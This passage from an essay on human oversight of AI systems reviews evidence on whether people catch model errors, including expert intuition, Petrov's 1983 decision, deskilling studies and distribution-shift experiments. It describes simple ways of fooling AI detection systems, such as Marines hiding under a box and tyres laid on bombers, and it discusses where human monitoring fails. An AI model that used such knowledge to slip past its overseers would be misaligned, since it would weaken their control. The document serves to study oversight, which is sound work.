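### What the overseer gets to see

In all of these experiments, people saw the picture itself, but an overseer may see only a label and a confidence score, or a marker on a map. A successful attack can produce exactly the same label and score as a genuine detection. The overseer then has no reason to doubt the label unless it is absurd in context, like a toaster on a motorway, or another source contradicts it.

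Missed detections are worse, because they leave no label to question. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) gives an example, which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

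To fool the robot, the Marines only had to guess what six days of walking had left out of its training data, which required no gradients. According to the book passage in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the pair under the box were giggling and the man behind the tree was smiling. A sentry watching the raw video would very likely have noticed a tree walking towards the robot, but one relying on the system to mark intruders would have seen nothing marked. This was a single informal test with no human lookouts for comparison, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not show what AI could do by 2023.

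The other well-known military case is less certain. In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid across Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base. A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers. Business Insider was more cautious and noted a rival theory that the tyres were shields. Moore was illustrating how models fail, not reporting a test result. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* had earlier described the tactic's effectiveness as unknown.

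How people interpreted the same images is easier to establish. The first images were too coarse to show what the coverings were, but observers could tell that they showed bombers with something strange on top. An overseer with the raw image could also recognise the target and see that its appearance had changed, but an overseer with only the model's output might see an apparently empty parking area. If a missile matches images by itself in the last part of its flight, there may be no person viewing them.

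People also adapt to a new disguise faster than developers can retrain a model. Moore worried about spending six months on retraining, only for the adversary to put something else on the wings the next day. When Russian trucks appeared in zebra stripes in 2026, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that "A human can easily detect the disguise", but that a classifier would need thousands of new training images. His group's article, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), adds that people still fly battlefield drones remotely, so for now a human can still spot the disguised trucks.

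Putting the raw image next to each label would let an overseer catch wrong labels, but it would not reveal a Marine under a cardboard box. To find him, someone has to look at images in which the software found nothing. Those are usually the great majority, and organisations often install the software so that people don't have to watch them.

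## When expert judgement holds up in a new situation

Most of the people in those experiments were volunteers looking at pictures. Hospitals and air-defence units usually use specialists as overseers, hoping that people with years of practice will sense trouble that a model misses. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust that kind of intuition.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

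Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were often right. They spent several years comparing their views, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

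- The environment has high validity, which means that there are stable relationships between cues someone could identify and what happens next, or between cues and the results of possible actions.
- The expert has had an adequate chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Both conditions follow from the idea that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something stored in memory. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't at first explain how, but interviewers eventually drew out a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. An experienced stock picker has as much practice but no comparable cues to learn, because a share's price already reflects what the public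 knows about it.

An expert's confidence is not a substitute for checking the two conditions. Kahneman and Klein think that skilled intuitions feel the same as any others to the person having them. Expertise is also uneven. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud, and may not know where their skill ends.

The two conditions also help explain when software does better than people. In a review of 136 studies that compared professionals with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, the formulas were better in 63, the professionals were better in 8, and neither was better in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage mainly to weak cues, which formulas apply consistently and people do not. They think software also does better in very predictable settings, where people's attention occasionally lapses. People therefore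 have their best chance of matching or beating software in settings between these two extremes. But Kahneman and Klein also say that a formula needs stable conditions, and that a person should supervise it and watch for relevant changes in the environment.

### Experts have a training distribution too

In a new situation, both conditions may fail for the expert as well as for the model. The cues may no longer mean what they used to, and nobody has had time to practise. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters' sense of how long a burning building will stand comes from buildings with intact shielding.

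The expert's past cases are a kind of training distribution, and the skyscraper is outside it. Like models, people can fail without any sign that something is wrong, especially when the relation between input and answer changes. In the spring of 2020, for example, long experience with influenza would have made a doctor feel more certain of the wrong diagnosis for a COVID-19 patient.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that experts don't rely only on recognition. They can also reason from causes, so a firefighter who learns about the missing shielding knows that steel weakens when it gets hot, even without having seen it happen in that kind of building. They can get information from outside the system, for instance by phoning someone. And they may notice that a situation doesn't fit, even when they can't say why. Klein's work is mostly about this last ability.

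### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders at fires make decisions with no time to compare options. They expected to find commanders weighing just two options, but the commanders usually considered only one. Klein called the process recognition-primed decision-making. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, it goes roughly like this:

1. The commander recognises the situation as similar to ones in a repertoire built up over a decade or more.
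2. The recognition brings a plausible course of action to mind.
3. The commander imagines carrying it out in the situation at hand.
4. If it works in imagination, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it, or moves to the next most plausible option when no easy fix exists.

The first two steps depend on having seen something similar before, but the third depends on understanding how fires and buildings behave, which may still apply when the overall situation is new. The method should therefore lose less reliability there than pure pattern-matching would, provided that the commander's mental model includes whatever is unusual about the case.

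Recognition also creates expectations, and a violated expectation can be a warning. The best-known example is a house fire in Cleveland, which Police Magazine's *Extra Sensory Policing* retells from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink*. A lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what they took to be a kitchen fire. In TD Magazine's (2010) version, he suddenly shouted, "There's something wrong. Get out now!" Moments later the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) explains that the fire didn't match the lieutenant's pattern for kitchen fires. The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, the fire was oddly quiet, and it didn't respond to water as expected.

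Some researchers treat noticing a problem and diagnosing it as separate processes. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) studied 52 incidents and interviewed wildland firefighters and surgeons. They define problem detection as the point when people "first become concerned" that events may be going wrong and may require action. Klein, Crandall and colleagues (2005) explicitly set aside the later attempt to identify the problem.

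Noticing that something was wrong was enough in Cleveland because there was a safe thing to do whatever the cause. An overseer who can hold a shot or send a scan to a colleague is in a similar position, and needs much less knowledge than one who must produce the right answer. But a pilot whose instruments disagree in mid-flight can't simply stop, and still has to work out which instrument to believe.

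The evidence that experts can detect anomalies comes from incidents in which somebody detected a problem, or might have. Nobody counted the times a lieutenant felt uneasy, pulled the crew out and the floor held, so there is no way to calculate how often such feelings are right. Controlled experiments don't fill this gap very well, because they usually present participants with the problem instead of leaving them to discover it. In a comment on Edge, Kahneman called Klein "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition", although he also wanted more psychologists like Klein.

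### What Petrov knew in 1983

Stanislav Petrov's dismissal of a Soviet missile warning is the standard example of human judgment in an unprecedented situation. Nearly everything known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, since the Soviet authorities kept the incident secret until the 1990s. He and the people who have studied the case mention several cues:

- The number of missiles. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles", he told the Washington Post, in a remark quoted in an article held by the National Security Archive. According to Chatham House, he also doubted that a first strike would come from a single base.
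- The lack of confirmation. Operators in a supporting unit told him that they had registered no missiles, as he recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The protocol said to decide from the computer readouts anyway.
- An alert that was too good. The system gave its reading the highest level of reliability. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get that far, and Petrov wasn't sure this was possible in the circumstances.
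- The system's record. The satellites had gone into service in a hurry, and Chatham House reports that 12 of them had already failed.
- A feeling in his gut, which he mentioned alongside the rest.

These cues aren't equally good. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) that the satellites were supposed to extend the Soviet warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, because ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon. Petrov decided in under five minutes. If the missing confirmation was from those radars, its absence should hardly have reassured him, because they could not yet have detected warheads even in a real attack.

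The count of five missiles was a stronger cue, but it depended on the weather. Forden and his co-authors think that sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, at an angle that occurs only around the equinox, and that each reported launch was a different cloud starting to reflect. More clouds might have produced a more convincing number of launches.

Petrov can't have met both conditions for recognising an American first strike, since there had never been one to give him practice with feedback. He did have practice with malfunctioning computers, as an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the centre's main computer. His skilled intuition was therefore probably about the machine, and his view of how a war would start was an untested inference. This fits the idea that expertise is patchy, and suggests that someone overseeing an AI system may need to know how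 the system tends to fail at least as much as they need to know the subject.

Chatham House points out that programmers could include a rule about the number of missiles in a warning system, but could not anticipate every such rule. This objection was decisive against the software of 1983 but is weaker against present-day language models, which could probably infer from a description of the situation that five missiles would be an odd first strike. They would be less likely to know that the warning system had been rushed into service unless someone told them.

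The outcome depended partly on luck. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that any of the others would have raised the alarm. He also put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50 and said he was never sure it was false.

Even so, his choice was defensible at those odds, because the two possible mistakes were not equally bad. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, A the extra harm from dismissing a real attack, and B the harm from confirming a false one. Confirming is better only if

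p × A > (1 − p) × B.

At p = 0.5, this depends only on whether A is larger than B. Dismissing a real attack would have left the Soviet leadership with less warning time, though the radars would still have picked up the warheads later. Confirming a false one might have started a nuclear war. Petrov doesn't seem to have reasoned in exactly this way, and he told the BBC that nobody could have corrected his mistake. But the comparison shows that an overseer can make a good decision without being able to tell whether the machine is right.

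It's also unclear how much depended on Petrov. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the Soviet General Staff automatically, because he remembered people calling him to ask for more information. Chatham House describes a general belief that the Soviet Union planned to launch only once it was under attack, not on a warning alone.

Less than four weeks earlier, on 1 September 1983, ground controllers in the same armed forces had mistaken a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace for an American reconnaissance plane they had been tracking. According to Chatham House, the fighter pilot who followed the airliner reported that it had flashing lights. This was a sign that the identification might be wrong, but it raised no alarm on the ground. The pilot received the order to fire, and all 269 people on board died.

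### Three American jets over Kuwait

A more recent case also suggests that people can badly misread an unfamiliar situation. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

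The announcement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Wall Street Journal then reported, citing sources briefed on preliminary assessments, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have hit all three jets with three missiles, according to Air Data News. The pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. But 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* mentions other reports that blame surface-to-air missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still attributes the three losses to friendly fire without naming a shooter, so the pilot's role has been reported in the press but is not an official finding.

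If the press reports are right, a trained human pilot made the same mistake three times. A person can stop a run of errors, as Scharre hopes, only after learning of the first. A pilot who believes a group of aircraft is hostile has no reason to spare the second after hitting the first, and the hit may feel like confirmation.

The conditions for developing skilled intuition were probably poor. Kahneman and Klein count warfare as a high-validity environment despite its uncertainty, because better moves reliably improve the chance of success. But few pilots get to practise telling allies from attackers while drones, missiles and coalition jets share the same sky, and even fewer get quick feedback on their mistakes.

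An opinion article in Defense Daily argues that the Kuwaiti operators made no error, because they correctly followed procedures that assumed a shared picture of the airspace which did not exist. No official finding has confirmed this either. If it is true, the case is evidence about the operators' information more than their judgment. A person's ability to draw on outside knowledge does not help if the relevant knowledge, here the location of friendly jets, never reaches them.

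Another American fighter was lost to fratricide, the military term for attacks on one's own side or allies, on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes a preliminary assessment that attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear from that wording whether the crew or the equipment made the error. We cannot tell from these incidents how often people misidentify aircraft, because nobody has published the number of times they correctly held their fire.

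### Losing the practice that built the skill

Automation threatens the second of the two conditions, practice with feedback. Suppose a model handles 900 familiar cases out of 1,000 and refers the other 100 to a specialist. The specialist now gets a tenth of the practice, all of it on cases where the right answer is hardest to establish. They also see fewer ordinary cases, and the Cleveland lieutenant learned what a kitchen fire should feel like from ordinary kitchen fires.

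The most direct evidence that using AI may weaken experts' unaided judgement comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. It compares examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

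This is a worrying drop, but the study was observational. Once the centres had AI, they used it for some patients and not others, so the two groups of patients may have differed, and so may the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the software's prompts, which would be easier to reverse. And the study measured performance on routine examinations, so it doesn't show whether doctors also became worse at recognising something truly unusual.

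Automation can also prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised experiment with 52 software developers, who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an overseer of AI-written code most needs. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show whether the difference would persist over a career.

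One remedy is to have people do some cases unaided or train in simulators so that they stay in practice. Kahneman and Klein give some grounds for optimism about training, since fire commanders build their repertoires partly from fires they have only imagined or discussed. Interviews with the neonatal nurses also led to a programme that taught newer nurses the early signs of infection. But people can only rehearse scenarios that somebody has thought of, and a simulator's designers may leave out the same conditions that the AI's developers left out of the training data.

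## Do people notice when a model is outside its training data?

The argument's second premise is that overseers notice when something is wrong. Even an overseer who could judge a case correctly prevents no error if they accept the model's wrong answer. Only a few experiments have compared how people treat a model inside and outside its training distribution, and their results seem to conflict. More studies have tested whether people catch wrong outputs of any kind.

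### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues suggested that people might be better at spotting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, and tested the idea on three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher.

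The researchers trained a simple model for each task on only part of the data. The pretrial model learned from defendants aged 25 or over and the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were out of distribution. The biography model learned from texts of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were out of distribution. Each task had 1,296 online participants in six groups, which got different amounts of help from the model. Everyone judged ten in-distribution cases and ten out-of-distribution ones. One group worked without any help, which gives a baseline:

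| Task | People, in distribution | Model, in distribution | People, out of distribution | Model, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate in the two defendant tasks. People's accuracy also fell on young defendants, but by less than the models' did.

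In both defendant tasks, people gave the same answer as the model about ten percentage points less often when the defendant was young. They also agreed less with its wrong predictions in all six groups for pretrial release and in three of the six for reoffending. People seem to have noticed that the model was performing poorly.

However, the pretrial result also appeared in the group that never saw the model's predictions and so can't have been reacting to them. When there are only two possible answers, agreeing with a wrong prediction just means getting the case wrong yourself. This group's result therefore measures how good people's own judgment was on the cases the model got wrong (J in the catch-rate formula), not whether they noticed that the model was outside its training data. Seeing the predictions made people do worse on such cases when the defendants were young, as the groups that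 saw predictions agreed with significantly more of the wrong ones than the unaided group did.

With biographies, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the short texts it had not trained on. The difference was under four percentage points and was statistically reliable in only one group, which saw the model's predictions with the important words highlighted. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts gave people too little information, so they relied on the model. But the extra agreement was mostly with correct predictions, and it also appeared among people who saw no predictions. Unaided people were also more accurate on the short texts, so some of the agreement probably arose because people and the model independently reached the right answer.

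No group reliably beat the model alone on unfamiliar cases, although the gap between the aided groups and the model was smaller there. The gap can shrink even if overseers don't notice that cases are unfamiliar. Suppose an overseer overrides a model that chooses between two answers on a random 20% of cases. If the model is right on 90 cases out of 100, the overrides spoil 18 right answers and fix 2 wrong ones, leaving 74 right, 16 fewer than the model alone. If unfamiliar conditions lower the model to 60 right answers, overriding the same random 20% spoils 12 and fixes 8, leaving 56 right, only 4 fewer than the model alone.

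### Relying on the model because the case feels hard

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. They found that people relied on the model more when cases were out of distribution, where it performed worse. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, summarise the proposed explanation that people thought their own performance was worse on these cases.

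Relying more on a model when a case seems hard is fairly reasonable, because someone who wants to be right should follow the model whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. But unfamiliar conditions may lower both accuracies, and people can sense the drop only in their own, because the case seems hard to them. Suppose someone is right on 75% of ordinary cases and believes the model is right on 70%, so they trust themselves. On an unfamiliar case, they sense that their own accuracy has dropped to 55%, still believe the model's is 70%, and follow the model. If the model's accuracy has actually dropped to 50%, they are now following it when their own judgment is more likely to be right.

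People often judge a model on little evidence. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) describes three experiments in which people had little objective information about a model's performance. According to Zhang and colleagues, it examines how people use a model's performance on decisions they feel confident about to decide how much to rely on it. This is a poor test for unfamiliar conditions because the cases a person finds easy are often common ones, which the model has probably seen in training too. The model may do well on all of them and lead people to trust it too much elsewhere.

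One possible remedy is to help people judge their own ability more accurately. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, report that calibrating people's self-confidence improved their performance when working with AI and made their reliance on it more rational in some respects. But someone who judges their own accuracy perfectly can still badly misjudge the model's.

### Making the same correction everywhere

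When a model predicts a number, such as next month's sales, people can adjust it rather than simply accept or reject it. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people adjust predictions more for outliers (cases unlike the training data) than for inliers (ordinary cases).

Participants who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers did not vary their adjustments enough. On average, their final answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only inliers or only outliers.

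People in the unmixed groups, who saw only one kind of case, were able to make useful corrections. When the kinds were mixed, people had difficulty recognising which correction the next case needed. Suppose a model's predictions are 2 units too low on ordinary cases and 10 too low on outliers. Someone who sees only outliers can learn to add about 10, but someone who sees both and adds 6 every time will be off by 4 on every case. Most overseers also see unusual cases scattered among routine ones.

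*Warnings and Endorsements* reports a second experiment in which a warning that a case's values were outliers reduced the deviation from the best prediction by an average of 35%. An endorsement, which told people that the values were ordinary, reduced it by 28%, and using both alerts reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the alerts still worked when some cases were only just outside the range of the training data.

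These are large improvements for such a simple measure, but if the first experiment's figures carry over, halving the deviation would still leave it well above that of the unmixed groups. The alerts also required a way to identify outliers. This is easy when a single number lies outside a known range, but much harder for an image or a paragraph of text, which requires an OOD detector.

### Why these findings can all be true

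The three groups of researchers measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted how often people's answers matched the model's, though some would have matched anyway. Chiang and Yin measured reliance, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured how far people adjusted the model's number. Someone could rely on a model more when a case feels hard but still adjust its answer by the usual amount when they do correct it.

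The tasks also gave people different reasons to doubt the model. In Liu and colleagues' pilot interviews, participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. One participant could not see why a violent offence should make a violation of release terms less likely. People may therefore rely on the model less when a shift produces absurd-looking explanations, and more when it just makes the case harder. They could react in either way without recognising that the case is outside the training data.

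Predicting the direction in a new setting from any of these experiments would be risky. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted formulas for combining human and model forecasts on some topics and tested them on a topic left out of the fitting. The relationship between human and model forecasts sometimes changed a lot between topics, in ways that were hard to anticipate.

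People may do better if they decide where to trust a model before it is deployed. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to help moderate comments. The workers searched a set of comments, checked the model's judgments, and picked keywords for which those judgments seemed reliable. The model would then act only on comments containing those words. Its flags were more often correct with these rules than without them, even when it had been trained on data from a different source. But that out-of-distribution model was reliable in too few places, and it still did worse than flagging every comment that contained a chosen keyword.

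### Correct information on the same screen

Most studies of whether people catch wrong outputs do not involve distribution shift. They are still relevant because someone who can't catch an error with the correct information in front of them is unlikely to catch one in unfamiliar conditions.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report's risk from 1 to 20. Some scores were wrong, mostly by a little, because a technical fault made database queries return zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and analysed decisions on 11,802 reports.

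The screeners used their own judgment as well as the scores. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they sent almost 60% of the reports for investigation, compared with about 30% of other reports with scores in that range. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

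Screeners found it harder to catch scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool marked the reports it rated riskiest as "mandatory", so screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close them. They investigated 66% of all reports with this mark and a modestly smaller share, 57%, of those that had it by mistake.

Several things made the screeners' job easier than it would be under distribution shift. They could hear the caller and open the original records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The model was working normally on bad inputs, so anyone who looked up the real inputs had the information needed to judge the case. Even so, the screeners seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have discovered the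 fault if the tool had displayed the values it used.

Nurses had much less success. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by the researchers who ran the study, describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. They could always see the patient's vital signs and lab results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

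Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance here means how well people's concern separated emergencies from other patients, so it can fall by more than 100%. If someone's average concern is 7 for emergencies and 4 for the rest, the gap is 3. A 100% fall reduces it to zero, and a 120% fall makes it −0.6, which means they worry slightly more about the non-emergency patients.

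The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so people could have corrected many of its errors. But the participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and they lost their advantage over the algorithm. The highlighted data made little difference, even when it contradicted the prediction. Most participants were undergraduates, and the worst figures are for the most misleading predictions, so those figures do not describe an average shift on a ward. However, a model may produce such misleading predictions in unfamiliar conditions.

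De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for automation bias among the screeners and distinguished two forms of it. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a nurse moves on after a "low risk" rating. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

An experiment with Greek teachers isolates the effect of being told that an output came from AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, along with everything they needed to spot the error. Some teachers were told that a person had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part, and the work had received five points but deserved eight.

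According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers were less likely to correct overly harsh marks if they thought AI had given them, which widened the gap between the revised mark and a fair one by 22%. They corrected overly generous marks about equally often whether or not they thought AI had given them. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. One of the researchers suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. If so, an overseer's willingness to object depends partly on whether the AI errs on the harsh or the generous side, which has nothing to do with how familiar the case is to the model.

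### What earlier answers lead people to expect

Overseers form expectations from a model's past answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of this across 79 tasks. People saw a language model get one question right or wrong, then judged where else it might succeed. Their judgments were regular enough for software to predict.

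These patterns did not always match the models' real abilities. Someone who sees a model solve a difficult problem may well expect it to handle an easier one, as a person would. If b is the believed chance of a right answer, G the gain from one and C the loss from a wrong one, it makes sense to use the model when

b × G > (1 − b) × C, or b > C / (G + C).

When a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model is worthwhile only if a person is more than 90% confident that it will be right. People then use the model only where they are most confident in it, and misplaced confidence does the most harm. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes were very harmful, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Models have improved greatly since then, so that ranking is out of date, but the problem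 would remain for any model that fails on questions people expect it to get right because of its past successes.

Past success can also slow people's reaction to a change. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment with 100 participants and 30 positions. For one group, the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 positions and 20% after that, with no change in the players' unaided ability.

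These players chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten positions before the change. This fell to 20.8% in the next five, about what someone would score by following every piece of advice, then recovered to 32.8% in the last five. Of the 48 players with an adequate starting level, only 4 returned to 90% of that level. People began to adapt, but slowly, and the drop in the quality of the advice was far larger than most real shifts would produce. A decline from 80% to 70% would be much harder to detect in ten decisions.

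The best-known workplace example is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It compared tasks inside and outside the "frontier" of what the AI could do well (described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026). On a business problem chosen to be outside it, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. They were skilled professionals, and many in the comparison group solved the problem without GPT-4. "Outside the frontier" means that the model did badly on the task, which may or may not have been unlike its training data.

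### How often people keep a right answer

Two of the other experiments that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed come close to directly measuring whether people notice. In one, 244 people made judgments about art, and in the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made judgments about skin conditions. In both, people gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The advice was wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

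Looking only at those five cases, the share of people's first answers that were right is P(J), and the share of right first answers that they kept is roughly P(N | J). Time pressure played no part, so multiplying the two should give the catch rate:

| Experiment | Right at first, P(J) | Right answers kept, P(N \| J) | Product | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 51.2% | 66.6% | 34.1% | 34.0% |
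| Dermatology | 51.0% | 85.1% | 43.4% | 43.9% |

The product is very close to the observed result. Small differences are expected because the second column averages over participants and some people may have changed a wrong answer to a right one. Experienced people resisted bad advice more than the art participants did, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this to experience alone. In both experiments, people missed more of the AI's errors because they misjudged the difficult cases themselves than because they gave in to the AI.

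These figures may overstate how well people would do in real oversight, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The nurses saw the prediction together with the patient's data and had no answer of their own to defend.

In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 cases where it was right, so some of what looks like noticing is just a general reluctance to follow advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar problem with richer displays of the AI's advice. The displays raised the rate of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed correct advice more often. Participants got no better at telling good advice from bad, and their overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

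### What helped people catch errors

People made very good use of AI help in at least one experiment. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to identify everyday objects in distorted pictures with help from one of three AI models (*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*). People improved with all three models, including one that was less accurate than they were. Their combined accuracy was close to the theoretical maximum, which counts a picture as right if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone.

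The conditions were unusually favourable. People are experts at recognising cats and chairs. Participants had to rate their confidence each time, and they saw the correct answer after every picture, so they could learn where the AI was weak. The models had also trained on the same kinds of distortion. The result shows that people can learn a model's weaknesses when those weaknesses stay the same, but a distribution shift changes them.

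| Study | What people had besides the output | Relevant experience | Result when the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | The picture, and the right answer after each trial | A lifetime of seeing such objects | Close to the best possible combination |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the original records | Had made the decision without the tool | Corrected many scores that were too low |
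| Goulas and colleagues | The student's work | Working teachers | Corrected harsh marks less if labelled as AI |
| AI Frontiers | Vital signs and lab results | Mostly nursing students | Worse than with no AI |
| Liu and colleagues | A few facts about the defendant | None required | Agreed with more wrong predictions than unaided people did |

Overseers seem to need independent information, since someone who has only the output can do little except accept it or reject it at random. But that information clearly isn't enough, because the nurses had the patient's data and the teachers had the student's work.

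Human oversight seems to help more when people have information the model never received. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did better when they had contextual information about a patient that the AI lacked, but did no better on average when they received the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, though both may depend on the same features of the image. If an unusual shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

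Explanations are a weaker substitute. Zhang and colleagues gave 200 people the profession-guessing task, with a model that was wrong on some biographies. Highlighting the words behind each prediction made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the profession was easy to guess. The benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, and the highlights may have made people accept more wrong answers on the hardest ones. People who know the answer can see that the highlighted words are irrelevant, but others may find them persuasive.

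## Automatic detectors that call in a human reviewer

If overseers often fail to notice when inputs are unlike a model's training data, software might alert them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The warnings that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested checked a value against a known range. Detectors for images and sound recordings can't do that, so they rely on numbers that the model already computes.

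### How a detector scores an input

A typical classifier turns an input into a list of numbers called features, then into a raw score for each category, and finally into probabilities. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, describe the detector as an addition to this process:

1. The classifier processes the input x as usual.
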